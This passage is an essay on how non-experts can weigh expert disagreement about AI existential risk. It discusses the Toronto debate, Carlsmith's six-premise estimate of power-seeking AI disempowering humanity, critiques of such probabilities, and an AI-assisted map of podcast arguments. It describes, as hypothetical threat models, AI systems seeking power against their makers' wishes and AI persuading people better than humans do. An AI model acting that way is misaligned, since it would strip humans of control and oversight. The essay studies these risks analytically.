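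One exchange in Toronto gave listeners a little direct justification. LeCun had explained how engineers could make AI safe, and Bengio replied that anyone who proposes a solution must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". A layperson can check this step, since nobody designs safety limits for a machine that couldn't hurt anyone. But it supports only the conclusion that AI would be dangerous without the engineering. Jet engines would also be dangerous without safety engineering, yet people fly every day. Bengio's reply doesn't address whether LeCun's engineering would work, which is an esoteric question.

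A second exchange is harder to score. Mitchell argued that a machine smarter than people in every way would understand what they meant, so it wouldn't wipe them out while trying to fix the climate. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the obvious reply, that a machine might understand our wishes perfectly and not care about them. But according to Video Highlight, the side in favour argued elsewhere in the debate that greater intelligence wouldn't make AI care about humans, just as it wouldn't have made Hitler kinder. Listeners who follow the subject will recognise this as an answer to Mitchell, but others may not see the connection and may think her point went unanswered.

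On malicious use, each side had a reply to the other's arguments. Tegmark asked how anyone would stop a person from giving a powerful open-source AI a murderous goal. LeCun answered that many more people would be using more powerful AI to stop that person. He granted that attackers sometimes have the advantage but saw no reason why they always would with AI. Tegmark's side doubted that defenders could keep up. This exchange is a draw by Goldman's test, and a novice would have to know whether attack is easier than defence to break the tie.

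People who know the subject also disagree about who argued better. Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased, thought the sceptics' arguments were far weaker. One reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and that Tegmark had kept attacking positions nobody held. Bengio also had to correct von Wendt's summary, which had listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. This was a figure for superhuman AI, and Bengio had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

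### Polish and ease

Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly someone responds as a sign of expertise. An expert who has met an objection many times will usually have an answer ready. But so will a well-coached witness, and Goldman calls the use of such signs "a very delicate matter". He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people can be paid for it, as they can in court. Levy's well-prepared lobbyist poses the same problem in a public dispute.

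How a debater comes across can also depend on who else is on stage. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate by comparison, so undecided listeners sided with LeCun. He suggested that Bengio might have done better beside someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky. If von Wendt is right, replacing one guest could have changed the vote, even if the evidence and everything LeCun and Bengio said had stayed the same.

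Clear explanations can also make listeners overconfident. In 2017 the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues had laypeople read science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and felt more confident about judging them, which the researchers call the easiness effect. A speaker who makes AI risk easy to follow may therefore leave listeners feeling that they can settle the question themselves, when they have only learned what one side thinks. Both sides in Toronto made arguments that were easy to follow, but Mitchell's were probably easier, because most people already know that earlier generations feared new technology, while few have thought about why a machine might protect itself.

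Fluent arguments are also becoming easier to produce. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An expert can instead write the argument down, number the premises and give each one a probability. Readers can then see which steps the conclusion depends on, and other experts can dispute a particular step. Christiano's estimate of 50/50 came without any steps for his critics to dispute.

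The best-known example in AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It concerns AI systems that can outperform the best humans at important tasks such as science and hacking, can make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would allow them to do. Carlsmith estimated the probability that six conditions would all be met by 2070. He gave each condition a probability that assumes the earlier ones have been met.

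| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
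| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent. If a reader thinks safe systems will be much harder to build than Carlsmith does, and raises the third figure from 40 to 80 per cent, the total doubles to about 10 per cent.

The list also makes it easier to see what LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about. They argued on the same side in Toronto, but Mitchell mostly disputed the first premise and LeCun the third. Suppose Mitchell persuades one reader to lower the first figure from 65 to 5 per cent, which reduces her total to 0.4 per cent. LeCun persuades another to lower the third figure from 40 to 4 per cent, which reduces his total to 0.5 per cent. In a survey that recorded only the totals, the two readers would seem to agree. But if engineers announced tomorrow that they could build such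 systems, the first condition would be met, and her estimate would jump to about 8 per cent while his would rise only to 0.8 per cent.

Breaking an argument into many steps tends to produce a low final probability, because most people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Six premises at 60 per cent each give about 5 per cent, while six at 90 per cent give about 53 per cent. Carlsmith's total also covers only AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes, so it leaves out other dangers, such as a murderer using an AI that does exactly what he asks.

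Other people did dispute the premises. Carlsmith published reviews of his argument in which some reviewers put the total probability far below 1 per cent and others put it above 50 per cent. They had all read the same careful argument, so stating premises clearly isn't enough to make experts agree. But a novice who compares the reviews can at least find out which premises the reviewers dispute.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gave only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which of the six figures had changed or why. He deserves credit for revising a published number, but people still quote the 5 per cent figure, which he gave up about a year after publishing it.

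### Whether the numbers should count

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the multiplication is correct but the inputs are worthless. They consider three ways of getting a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with orbits, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. The third is personal judgment, but nobody can measure how skilled a person is at judging a unique event. Multiplying six such judgments together only produces another judgment. A figure like 5.1 per cent may even do harm if a legislator trusts it as much as she would trust an actuary's figure.

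They recommend that governments adopt policies that would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and they oppose costly restrictions on AI that make sense only if the risk is high.

The best reply is that a legislator can't avoid relying on a probability by refusing to name one. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the chance, p, of a disaster costing 100 units. It prevents an expected loss of 50p, so it is worth its cost when p is above 2 per cent. A legislator who rejects it because nobody can estimate p is acting as though p were below 2 per cent, and she has no validated method for showing that either. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice has the same problem, because opposing restrictions that are worthwhile only if the risk is high makes sense only if the risk probably isn't high.

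The reply shows that some judgment about probability is unavoidable, but not that Carlsmith's is any good. A legislator would do better to ask whether her decision would change anywhere within the range of probabilities that informed people defend. If a precaution is worthwhile at both 0.5 and 50 per cent, she doesn't need to know who is right. If it is worthwhile only above 10 per cent, the experts' disagreement matters, and a careful table of premises won't settle it for her. Carlsmith's method is more useful to her for finding the step that needs investigating than for the overall probability it produces.

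### A map of both sides

Few experts set out their arguments as Carlsmith did, so some researchers have tried to do it for them. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about AI, partly to help observers judge which side's arguments to accept. The revised version covers nearly 500 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

The researchers used AI models to summarise each guest's views and break them into chains of premises, including unstated ones. A model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic did each step separately, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. The researchers paired every optimistic chain about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which made 9,182 pairs. For each pair that really disagreed, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which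 would remain even if the two people settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was the case) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Facts were the most common type of premise, but guests disagreed about them only half as often as would be expected from their number. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second attempt.

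Truong and colleagues describe the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists think engineers can control AI because they design it, while pessimists expect its abilities and failures to surprise its makers. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence, which was Mitchell's position in Toronto. Others argued, as LeCun did, that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Values seemed to matter more in the podcast's discussions of AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

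Podcast guests may leave their values unspoken, which would make disagreements about values look rarer than they are. The researchers answer that their method recovers unstated premises, and that 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises it found were unstated. They also point to a long collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, run by Rosenberg and colleagues, which likewise traced the dispute to expectations about the future. The agreement is reassuring because the two projects used very different methods.

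Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation, which shows that the models were good at extracting arguments. The method's reliability is less certain at the later steps, where the models decided where two arguments diverge. The table above also depends on those decisions, and for those steps the researchers report mainly how often the models agreed with one another. Models trained on similar text could share a mistake, as could experts who had the same teacher. A novice who distrusts AI companies may also notice that all three models came from companies with a stake in the debate.

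If the findings are right, they help a novice somewhat. She learns that she can't settle the matter by consulting her own values, and that a forecast such as "AI will improve gradually" deserves more of her attention than most of the facts the experts recite. But causal claims about how advanced AI would behave are esoteric statements, which she can't check. So although the map helps her ask an expert a better question, she still has to choose the expert.

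It is also unclear whether laypeople judge better with such a map. Truong and colleagues tested whether the models extracted arguments accurately, but they report no test on lay readers. The nearest evidence is a 2018 study by Simon Cullen and colleagues, which found that undergraduates who spent a term learning to map arguments improved at logical reasoning more than a comparison group did. Making maps is much harder work than glancing at one, though, and the easiness effect gives reason to worry that a tidy diagram could make readers overconfident. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, people who learned that an opponent thought differently from them became less open to the opponent's arguments. A good test would give some laypeople a map and others an ordinary debate on a question whose answer the researchers knew, then compare how often each group was right.

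Openness may not make experts more trusted. In *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), the philosopher Byron Hyde argued that transparency raises trust when it reveals good news and lowers it when it reveals bad news, because people expect science to be more certain than it is. An expert who shows that her 5 per cent estimate rests on six guesses is revealing bad news, and she may lose listeners to a rival who sounds sure. Hyde wants schools and scientists to address this problem by teaching people that science is fallible, not by lying. Until they do, a novice who wants to reward openness will probably find the more open expert less impressive.
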